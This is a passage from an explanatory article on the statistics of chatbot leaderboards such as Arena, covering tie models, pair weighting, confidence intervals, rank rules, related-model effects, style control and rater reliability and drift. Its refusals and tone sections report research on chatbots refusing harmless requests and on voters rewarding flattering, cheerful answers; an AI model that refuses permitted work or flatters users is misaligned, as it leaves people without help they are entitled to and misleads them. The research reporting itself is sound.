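They also found that the gap between two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often they tied, except in the most unequal tenth of matchups, where ties were 4% to 11% less likely. This is weaker evidence than it seems. In 1970 Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to give ties their own probability:

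$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\gamma_A \gamma_B}}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B + \nu\sqrt{\gamma_A \gamma_B}}$$

The number $\nu$ sets how common ties are overall. In this model, closely matched competitors tie only slightly more often than less evenly matched ones. If equal models tie 35% of the time, two models that split their decisive votes 64–36 tie 34% of the time, and two that split them 76–24 tie 32% of the time. Davidson's model therefore predicts roughly the nearly flat pattern in Tang and colleagues' data.

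P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper had proposed a different extension in 1967, in which a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both extensions to 1.37 million Arena votes, 20.4% of them ties. A single tie setting for all models fitted badly. With the Rao–Kupper model, the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair was about 104, and it fell to about 17 when tie rates could vary from model to model.

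That version needed 2,709 fitted numbers instead of 130, and it reduced the average prediction error per vote by less than half a percent. It is probably the better choice for predicting how often two particular models will tie. For a ranking, counting a tie as half a win for each model is a reasonable shortcut.

### Common and rare matchups

Arena gives less weight to votes on common matchups because the scores can otherwise depend on which pairs of models met most often. This happens when win rates only roughly follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If they followed it exactly, any mix of pairs would lead to the same scores given enough votes.

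The number of votes on each pair can change the scores even when the win rates stay the same. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60–40. With 100 votes on each pair, A leads B by 47 points. If A and B meet 1,000 times and the other pairs still meet 100 times each, the fit gives more weight to the A–B result, and A's lead over B grows to 67 points.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues correct for uneven sampling of pairs by dividing each vote's contribution to the fit by the probability of drawing that pair. The scores then estimate what would happen if all pairs met equally often. This weighting widens the margins of error because chance results in the few votes on a rare pair count for more. Arena introduced an improved version in July 2025, partly because new models start with few votes and retired ones can't collect any more.

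### Margins of error

Until July 2025, Arena estimated its margins of error with a resampling method called the bootstrap. If the record holds a million votes, a computer draws a million votes from it at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. The computer fits the scores to this new record, then repeats the process many times. The range that holds the middle 95% of a model's scores is its 95% confidence interval.

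Resampling is sound but slow, because every repetition needs a new fit. Arena replaced it with a formula that needs only one. With many votes, the errors in the scores approximately follow a bell curve, with variances and covariances given by

$$V = H^{-1} M H^{-1}$$

The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the likelihood falls from its peak; the sharper the fall, the more certain the scores. The matrix $M$ measures how much individual votes differ from the predicted outcomes. A model's interval is its score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

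Chiang, Zheng and colleagues had already chosen this formula over resampling in their 2024 paper, after a simulation showed that it gave narrower intervals in large samples. This formula also remains valid when the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe the true win rates exactly. Arena compared the two methods before switching and found that their results agreed very closely. The new weighting, introduced at the same time, had more effect because it widened the intervals, so more models tied in rank.

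### From intervals to ranks

Arena used to give each model the best rank its interval allowed, which was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own. Models with overlapping intervals could therefore share a rank. The rule favoured new models with few votes, because their intervals were wide and few models were clearly above them.

LMArena has since replaced the rule and now gives each model a unique rank based only on its score, with a rank spread from the best to the worst rank its interval allows. A model's worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of that model's interval. The table shows both rules applied to five invented models.

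| Model | Score | Interval | Old rank | New rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1495–1505 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1490 | 1479–1501 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1480 | 1470–1490 | 2 | 3 | 2–5 |
| D | 1472 | 1466–1478 | 3 | 4 | 3–5 |
| E | 1465 | 1456–1474 | 3 | 5 | 3–5 |

The new display is better because a reader can see that B might be first or third. But LMArena advises treating two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, and this rule produces too many ties. The spreads of A and C both include rank 2, yet A's whole interval is above C's. Comparing the intervals themselves is safer.

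Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. If each score has a margin of error of 10 points, the intervals overlap until the scores are 20 points apart. But if the errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is only about 14 points, because both errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions. A 15-point lead would then be statistically significant.

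A 95% interval misses the true score one time in twenty, so on a leaderboard of 427 models, about 21 would have a true score outside their interval. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues point out that guaranteeing every rank at once requires wider intervals.

### Is one score per model enough?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that odds multiply, and it is easy to construct cases where they don't. No set of scores can describe rock, paper, scissors, where each option beats one alternative and loses to the other. Differences between voters can also break the rule. Suppose half of all voters choose A over B, and B over C, 90% of the time, and the other half have no preference. Each half follows the model perfectly. Together, they choose A over B, and B over C, 70% of the time. The model then predicts that they choose A over C 84% of the time, but the true figure would be 74%.

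In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on 1.8 million Arena votes, cast between April 2023 and August 2024 on 129 models. AI companies release many near-copies, such as a large and a small version of the same model, and the researchers expected the rule to fail for these, for a reason the economist Gérard Debreu gave in 1960. Someone choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music will notice only the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more reliably than its general appeal would suggest. Choosing between one of the recordings and something entirely different depends more on taste.

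The researchers sorted pairs of models by how closely they were related, before using any votes. They then added a multiplier $k$ to the formula:

$$\ln(\text{odds of A over B}) = k\,(s_A - s_B)$$

For unrelated models, $k$ is 1. A higher value means votes are more one-sided than the scores predict. The main estimates leave out ties.

| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval | With ties as half wins |
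|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.19 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.10 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.06 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against the same other opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%. These win rates correspond to leads of 105 and 73 points on Arena's scale.

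Bakshi and colleagues also checked the result without fitting any multipliers. For each pair, they compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by the pair's results against shared opponents. If odds multiply, the two should rise one for one, giving a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, which strongly supports the Bradley–Terry model where Arena relies on it most, and 1.28 for versions of the same model.

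Launch timing probably doesn't explain these multipliers. Arena often tests a new model heavily at launch, when its opponents and voters may be unusual, but giving every model a separate score each week hardly changed the multipliers, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. A newer set of 135,634 votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. That set is too small to show that each one differs from 1 on its own, but together they clearly do.

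The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because only 17 pairs were versions of the same model. The multipliers are also much closer to 1 when ties count as half wins, as they do in Arena's scoring (last column of the table). Related models tie more often, in 44% of votes between versions of the same model compared with 35% between unrelated models, and these extra ties offset some of the one-sidedness of the decisive votes.

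Correcting for relatedness barely changed the leaderboard. On the 2024 votes, scores changed by 2.2 points on average, and none changed by more than 8. No model moved more than three places, and no two sibling models swapped order. About 89% of votes compared unrelated models, so the scores mostly depend on matchups where the formula works.

### Letting the votes show which models are alike

Ameli and colleagues had tried a more flexible approach to the same problem. They went back to Thurstone's idea that each item provokes a reaction that varies from one occasion to the next, and allowed the reactions to different models to vary together. The expected win rate then depends on

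$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\sigma_{AB}}}$$

where $\mu$ is a model's average score, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, a measure of how far the two models do well and badly on the same occasions. For near-copies the covariance is high, which makes the denominator small and the result one-sided. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions, if unrelated models have none.

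Ameli and colleagues estimated the covariances from the votes alone, without using information about which company made each AI model. The typical error in the predicted number of wins for a pair fell from about 30 to 17. They also charted the rankings from 12 statistical models. The highest-ranked AI models kept stable positions across these rankings, while lower-ranked ones moved more. The choice of statistical model therefore matters less to someone who only wants to know which AI models are near the top.

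Fitting existing votes better doesn't guarantee better predictions. When Bakshi and colleagues tested this kind of covariance model on held-back votes, it improved on plain Bradley–Terry by at most about 0.02% overall and did worse on pairs that were not in the data used to fit it. Their own correction, which used six extra numbers based on how the models were related, predicted held-back votes better, mostly because it predicted ties better. When they set that correction using older votes and applied it to newer models, they could not show that it improved the predicted odds of winning.

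So there is little reason to replace Arena's simpler fit for ranking models. The scores are less reliable for a laboratory comparing a new version of its model with the old one, because they make the two look more evenly matched than they are. The laboratory can avoid this problem by collecting direct votes between the two versions. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points, and more votes would reduce the error further. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many were collected.

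## Correcting for length, formatting and other rater biases

A Bradley–Terry score reflects every reason voters have for choosing an answer, including its length, layout and tone. If voters like long answers, models that write long answers score higher. Arena estimates the effect of some of these features and removes it from the scores, a method it calls style control.

### Length and formatting

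The simplest way to look for a length bias is to sort votes by the difference in length between the two answers and see which one won. Scale AI did this for Showdown, measuring length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

A difference of 2,000 tokens is large compared with the length of most answers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) studied 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. The average answer was about 800 tokens, and only a tenth were longer than about 1,700. The raw win rates also don't isolate the effect of length, because a longer answer may come from a better model or cover more of the question.

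Most chatbots format their answers with Markdown, a simple notation that websites turn into headings, lists and bold text. The average answer in Fradkin and colleagues' data had 13 bold passages and two headings. Formatting can influence votes more often on Arena than elsewhere. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that structured formatting was a relevant difference in 71% of comparisons in general Arena data, compared with 20% in PRISM, a dataset focused on questions about values.

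Some models lose votes because of their formatting. Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently use Markdown, and that both tended to rank low. When it controlled for Markdown alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth.

Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that people take a wait as a sign of careful thinking. Alternatively, slower answers may be better because the model does more work on them.

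### Tone and flattery

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used an AI model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and are disappointed if the insult is mild.

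Cheerful answers also tend to differ in length and formatting. When LMArena accounted for these differences in style, the estimated effect of a very positive tone fell by about a third. Emoji had almost no effect of their own. Correcting for tone as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's.

These results are only weak evidence that voters reward flattery. Positive tone and flattery overlap, and LMArena's example of a very positive answer begins "A very specific and delightful question!" But an answer can be cheerful without praising the user, and a chatbot can agree with a user's mistake in a calm tone. Measuring flattery properly would require checking whether voters prefer answers that endorse their own opinions, including wrong ones.

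Confidence also needs its own measure, because an answer with a neutral tone can still be worded very confidently. Fradkin and colleagues label assertive and tentative wording separately from positive and negative tone, so the two effects can be studied apart.

### Refusals

Arena asks visitors which answer best fits their needs, so an answer that declines the request is at a disadvantage. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites Pasch's (2025) analysis of about 50,000 Arena votes, in which answers that refused on ethical grounds had a win rate of 8%, compared with 36% for answers that did not. Pasch made no causal adjustment, so differences between the models or prompts involved may account for some of the gap, but it is probably too large for those differences to explain all of it.

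Kireyev used ordinary chat logs to test whether refusals affect how often users send another message. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users continued in each case. Of 13 reasonably precise estimates, seven showed that a refusal made another message less likely, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

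In other preference data, raters dislike refusals less. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusal did not strongly distinguish the answers people chose from those they rejected. The difference may come from who votes and what they ask. *Feedback Forensics* compared general Arena data with two other human feedback datasets and found that Arena voters, unlike the other raters, did not seem to prefer polite answers. Arena voters also gave little or no extra credit to answers that were less harmful or raised ethical considerations.

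The wording of a refusal also affects how people rate it. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), user studies have generally found that people prefer refusals that explain the reason and offer an alternative. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained 0.04%.

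When LMSYS introduced style control, it suggested that evaluators could also adjust for refusals. A model would then no longer lose points for declining to help with a crime, but it would also avoid the penalty for refusing harmless requests, which is a fault.

### Position and brand names

An answer's position on the screen might affect votes, for example if voters favour the one they read first. In the Arena votes from 2025 that Jung and colleagues analysed, the left-hand answer won 35.8% of the time and the right-hand answer 36.7%. This gave the right-hand answer 50.6% of decisive votes, an advantage of about 4 points on Arena's scale. Even a strong position bias doesn't favour any model if each appears equally often on both sides, but it does make each vote less informative.

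An evaluator could measure brand bias by showing the same pair of answers to some people with the models' names and to others without them. Arena's blind votes have no brand bias to measure because voters don't see the names. Its Side by Side votes wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because someone who picks two famous models may differ from a typical voter in other ways.

### How style control works

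LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control with four covariates, the extra variables in a statistical fit. They are the number of tokens, headings, lists and bold passages in an answer. For each vote and each feature $f$, the method computes

$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, though both pairs are 20 tokens apart. Normalising then puts the four features on a common scale, usually in units of one standard deviation, so that their effects are comparable.

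Style control adds these values to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\ln(\text{odds of A over B}) = s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

The fit estimates the scores $s$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ together. If the two answers match on all four features, every $z$ is approximately zero, so only the scores matter. The difference between two models' controlled scores therefore estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

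A coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning when $z$ rises by one unit. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, so a one-unit increase multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{0.249}$, or 1.28. Between two equally good models, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of decisive votes. The other effects were much smaller (see table).

| Feature | Coefficient | Value in Arena points | Coefficient if length is left out |
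|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

The features should be fitted together because answers with many lists also tend to be long. When LMSYS left length out, the estimated effect of lists included some of the effect of length, as the last column shows.

Suppose model A's answers average 600 tokens, model B's average 300, and A wins 60% of the decisive votes between them. The proportional difference in length is (600 − 300)/(600 + 300), or one third. For simplicity, this example skips the normalising step and uses an invented length coefficient of 0.9.

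A's log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, or a lead of 70 points. Length accounts for 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.30 of this, or 52 points. That leaves 0.105, or 18 points, so A would win about 53% of votes if the answers were equally long. With a coefficient of 1.5, length would account for 0.50, which is more than A's advantage, and B would rank 16 points above A.

The length coefficient is estimated from variation between answers, since every model writes more on some prompts than on others. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer than usual relative to their opponents', the fit attributes the extra wins to length. If model A's answers were always twice as long as model B's, the votes between them couldn't show whether A won because of its length or because it was better.

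### How the ranks moved

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, partly because people wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. Five models that tied for sixth place in the ordinary ranking were spread from fourth to eighteenth with style control.

| Model | Plain rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
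| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The changes were also large on the hardest prompts, where GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh. The latest version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first in both rankings. The new order was closer to what many users had expected, but that isn't independent evidence that it was more accurate.

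Corrections can also cancel each other out. In Scale AI's version, which also controls for loading time, the Markdown correction moved o3 up four places from ninth, but applying all the corrections together returned it to ninth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long responses, fell from first to fourth.

Arena later made style control the default for its ordinary chat rankings, evidently by 26 August 2025. On that date it announced an exception for its search leaderboard, which ranks models that search the web. Arena had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently, so it returned that leaderboard to plain Bradley–Terry while it investigated.

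This was a sensible precaution. A search answer may be long because it reports several sources, and readers may care more about its links than its headings. The four original covariates don't include the number of links. By contrast, the effects of style in ordinary chat seem steady enough to correct. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published in July 2025, found that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time.

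### Two corrections for battles inside chats

In May 2026 Arena added a covariate for each of the two biases it had found in votes from battles inside ordinary chats. The corrections apply to its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, so the search leaderboard again adds terms to the plain formula.

The first covariate corrects for raters' preference for the left-hand answer in battles that take place inside a chat. It marks those battles, and its coefficient is the extra log-odds that the left-hand model gets in them. Raters showed no such preference in ordinary battles in 2025, so a single position correction for all votes would have fitted both kinds of battle badly.

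The second covariate marks whether a model comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Suppose someone has been chatting with a Claude model when a battle begins between another Claude model and a Gemini model. The Claude model has an advantage because it shares a company with the earlier model, and the covariate keeps that advantage out of its score. Without this correction, a company whose models people often choose for ordinary chats would also gain points in battles.

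Arena didn't give the size of either coefficient in its announcement. LMArena had seen signs of the second bias a year earlier. When a visitor continues a chat after voting, the new pair of models starts from the winning answer. Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, but the drop was smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

This advantage may be partly real, since a model may be better at continuing code that a closely related model wrote. That helps a user halfway through a task but not someone choosing a model for a new one, so it makes sense to remove the advantage from a general ranking. Scale AI makes a similar correction in Showdown for the model the user was already talking to.

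### Does style control remove real quality?

Style control can score a model too low when length or formatting makes its answers more useful. Someone comparing three phone contracts may choose an answer with headings because it is easier to read, or a longer answer because it mentions a cancellation fee that the shorter one left out. Style control attributes part of either answer's success to style, even though the chosen answer was more useful.

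LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it more likely to be correct. If a model's longer answers are more accurate, the fit attributes some of the effect of that accuracy to length. Fradkin and colleagues' data suggest this could easily happen. They had an AI model grade every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and differences between models' average grades accounted for only 9% of the variation. The rest was between answers from the same model, and the length coefficient also depends on differences between a model's own answers.

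Fradkin and colleagues' study estimates the effects of accuracy and style together. Voters valued accuracy most, but style also mattered, so at least some of the preference for style is separate from accuracy as an AI model judges it. A second AI judge put 81% of answers in the same broad band of low, middle or high accuracy as the first, so the grades are reasonably consistent but far from perfect. They also don't capture everything that makes an answer good, such as whether it covers the whole question.

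Perhaps the best argument for controlling for style is that it is easy to change. Fradkin and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro what a user liked and estimated that its new answers would beat its original ones 68% of the time. This figure comes from their statistical model of voters' choices, not from new votes. How users value links accounted for 42% of the improvement over a new answer generated without the user's preferences. Still, a buyer who can get the preferred format by adding a few sentences to the prompt should care more about the differences that remain after controlling for style. Controlling for style also reduces developers' incentive to make answers longer just to climb the ranking.

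Many people never give a chatbot such instructions, though, so the plain ranking is closer to what they will experience. Style control also subtracts one average effect for everyone, but Fradkin and colleagues found that users' tastes for tables and length vary widely. A user who dislikes long answers may prefer a concise model by more than either ranking suggests.

Experiments could settle how much of the style effect is real quality. An evaluator could randomly show voters versions of the same answer with or without headings, so that any difference in votes would come from the headings. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials, but the 2025 analysis of tone was still observational. Until such results are available, publishing both the plain and controlled rankings is better than choosing one. If a model's rank changes little between them, the measured features probably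 don't explain it, but a large fall in the controlled ranking deserves a closer look.

Controlling for a feature also only shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, whichever models are competing, so it can't capture every effect of style. Bakshi and colleagues found that when two models' answers were similar in wording or formatting, votes were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted. In the 2025 votes, each standard deviation of similarity in wording multiplied the log-odds by about 1.12. Adding more of the usual style covariates wouldn't correct for this scaling.

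Style control can reduce the penalty for a short answer, but it does not correct for factual errors that voters miss, which is a more serious gap. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and AI judges answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

This seems to conflict with Fradkin and colleagues' finding that voters value accuracy most, but both can be true if voters penalize errors they can see, such as code that plainly doesn't do what they asked, and miss subtler ones. Fradkin and colleagues' model also assumed that higher accuracy never makes an answer less attractive, so they could have found that voters ignored accuracy, but not that voters preferred errors.

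Adding accuracy as another covariate would make the problem worse, because the fit would then remove the credit that models earn for being right.

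## Testing whether ratings are reliable and repeatable

Style control is meant to make a score more valid, meaning closer to measuring what its publisher says it measures. A score also has to be reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives roughly the same result. A score can have one quality without the other. If a crowd always voted for the longer answer, its votes would be perfectly reliable, but they would measure length. A thoughtful reader's opinion of ten answers may be the right thing to measure, but ten answers are too few to produce a repeatable ranking.

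The margins of error on Arena scores account only for random variation in which votes were collected. Researchers have to run separate tests to find out whether people agree about the same answers, or whether they would still vote the same way a year later.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. This share can be high even if neither rater reads the answers. Two people who each pick model A 85% of the time at random will agree on 74.5% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

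$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each model. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The table shows two invented matchups, each with 100 pairs of answers and two raters who must pick a winner.

| | Close matchup | One-sided matchup |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pick A | 40 | 75 |
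| Both raters pick B | 40 | 5 |
| Raters disagree (half each way) | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The raters in the one-sided matchup may have been careful despite their low kappa. Each picked B only 15 times, so they had few chances to show they could recognise B's better answers. Kappas from different sets of answers are therefore hard to compare. Krippendorff's alpha, which Song and colleagues used for translators, also corrects for chance and can handle more than two raters.

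### Crowd votes against expert judgements

The 2024 Arena paper compared votes from the site with expert judgements of the same answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues drew a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts, who were Berkeley graduate students, judged the answers blind, checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle.

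| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The paper took these agreement rates as evidence of decent vote quality. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles, so chance agreement was high too. Against Llama 2 13B, it won 81.2% of the time with the crowd and 89.4% with expert 1. Two raters who favored it at those rates would agree 74.6% of the time by chance, slightly more than the 72.8% observed. Assuming there were no ties, kappa between the crowd and an expert ranges from −0.07 to 0.42 across the four comparisons. Between the two experts, it is 0.51 in one matchup and 0.16 in the other. These values are rough because the sample is small, but the raw rates clearly make the agreement look better than it was.

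The crowd and the experts agreed that the same model was much better, but the experts gave it a larger lead. Its win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 76.3% in the crowd's votes, which corresponds to a lead of 203 Arena points. In the experts' votes it was 82.5% and 89.4%, which correspond to 269 and 370 points. Mistakes in some crowd votes could explain the difference, because random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%.

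Chiang, Zheng and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a right answer. They thought the crowd disagreed with experts more often mainly because voters overlooked factual errors. That can't be the full explanation, since expert 2 agreed with the crowd about GPT-3.5 Turbo more often than with expert 1. A more informative test would use closely matched models, where chance agreement is near 50% and individual votes affect the ranking more.

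### Taste or error

Two people who disagree about a poem may both be right, which is usually not true of a factual question. The 25 grades per answer in *Artificial Hivemind* show this kind of disagreement better than single votes do. Its researchers also had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers, ten pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts, and say whether their preference was strong or weak.

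*Artificial Hivemind* measures disagreement with Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of raters who chose option $i$. Entropy is 0 if all 25 raters choose the same option, about 1 if they split evenly between two options, and 2.32 if they spread evenly over five grades. Most pairs had high entropy, but it varied widely. On some pairs the raters spread almost evenly over all the options, while on others most of them agreed.

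This variation suggests that carelessness wasn't the main cause of the disagreement, because careless raters would disagree about as much on every pair. But raters may have guessed when they saw no real difference. If 25 raters guessed at random, between 8 and 17 of them would choose the first response about 96% of the time, so a 13–12 split doesn't prove that their tastes differ.

The grades can help to distinguish raters who disagree from raters who are indifferent. If 13 people give an answer a 5 and 12 give it a 1, they are probably not indifferent. If 13 give it a 4 and 12 give it a 3, they mostly agree that it is fairly good. Both splits have the same entropy, because entropy ignores the distance between grades, so an evaluator should also look at their spread. Asking the same people again is a more direct test, because someone with a real preference will usually repeat it, while someone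 who guessed between two answers will repeat the guess only half the time.

Low agreement between individuals doesn't make an average unreliable. If $r$ is the correlation between one rater's grades and another's, the averages of two separate groups of $k$ raters should have a correlation of

$$\frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

With $r = 0.22$ and 25 raters per group, the reliability of a group's average rating is 0.88. This helps explain how Song and colleagues got stable rankings from translators who agreed so little. When tastes differ, adding raters gives a more precise estimate of how people divide, but it doesn't reduce their disagreement.

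### Voters became harder to please

An average can also change because the raters' standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this on Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The study kept only battles between models with fixed versions, which were either published by the company as a dated version, such as gpt-4-0314, or available for anyone to download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

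The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. This estimate compares each pair of models only with itself, so a change in which models were on the site couldn't have produced the trend. The share rose for all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rise was just as clear when Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed the same voters over time, so a change in who was voting, from early enthusiasts to later sceptics, is unlikely to explain it.

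| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all votes | 1.71 |
| Same pair of models, January to August 2024 | 1.91 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The estimate for the same voter judging the same pair is the least precise because it uses only 11,642 votes. In the last row, people who first voted in 2024 were harsher than earlier newcomers, starting with their first recorded vote, so they probably arrived with higher standards, perhaps from using better chatbots elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise gradually.

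Voters' choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. That is consistent with a change of up to about 2 points either way over those seven months, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The evidence from 2023 is less clear, because the stronger model's share dropped during the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. By December it was still about 5 points below its May level.

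Chen, Zheng and Zhu also checked whether something other than the voters had changed:

- People might have started asking harder questions. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of prompts, along with the length of conversations, lowered the trend only to 1.57 points. It was 1.30 on easy English prompts.
- A company might have changed how it ran a supposedly fixed model. Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, the trend was 1.16.
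- Changes to the website might have steered people towards the button. Within the periods between changes to the voting page, the trend was between 1.03 and 2.61, depending on which changes the researchers counted.

These checks make it hard to attribute the whole rise to prompts, models or the website. They don't show whether voters demanded more or noticed more faults. The log also lists voters by a scrambled network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office. It ends in August 2024, so the monthly rate may be quite different now.

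The drift hid a large improvement in the models. The researchers estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half wins. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so that share alone would not have shown that chatbots had improved.

### Comparing ratings from different dates

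In an absolute rating, the rater compares an answer with a standard. Examples are grades, "both are bad" votes and judgements of whether an answer is acceptable. A choice between two answers is a relative rating. Evaluators should compare absolute ratings only if they come from the same period or have been corrected for drift. Relative ratings are safer to pool over time, though the 2023 results are a reason to check them too.

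Fixed reference models make the correction possible. Suppose "both are bad" votes on a model's battles rise from 15% to 22% over four months, while the share on battles between unchanged reference models rises by 6 points. Only 1 point of the 7-point rise is then specific to the model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this approach on 18 fixed models. Before the correction, 17 showed a significant rise, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. The researchers then estimated the drift for each model from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that drift, which cut the average to 0.19. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend, so the correction removes most of the drift but not all.

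An evaluator can get a stricter reference by saving a set of prompts and answers and asking new raters to judge them each period. Reusing the same set also rules out changes in the questions as a reason for changes in the ratings. The uncorrected figure is also worth publishing, since a company that wants to know whether customers are satisfied today has to meet today's standards.

Drift in absolute ratings can also affect Bradley–Terry scores if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two thirds of decisive votes, but the decisive share of all votes falls from 70% to 56%, about as much as it fell in 2024. If ties count as half wins, the stronger model's score falls from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its lead shrinks from 83 Arena points to 66. The order of the models stays the same, but they look more evenly matched. Fitting the decisive votes separately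 would show whether this has happened.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy

The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit treats every voter as equally reliable. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed an extension called Crowd-BT that estimates each rater's accuracy along with the scores. It gives rater $k$ a number $\eta_k$, the probability that the rater reports the true preference. If $p$ is the true probability that A beats B, then

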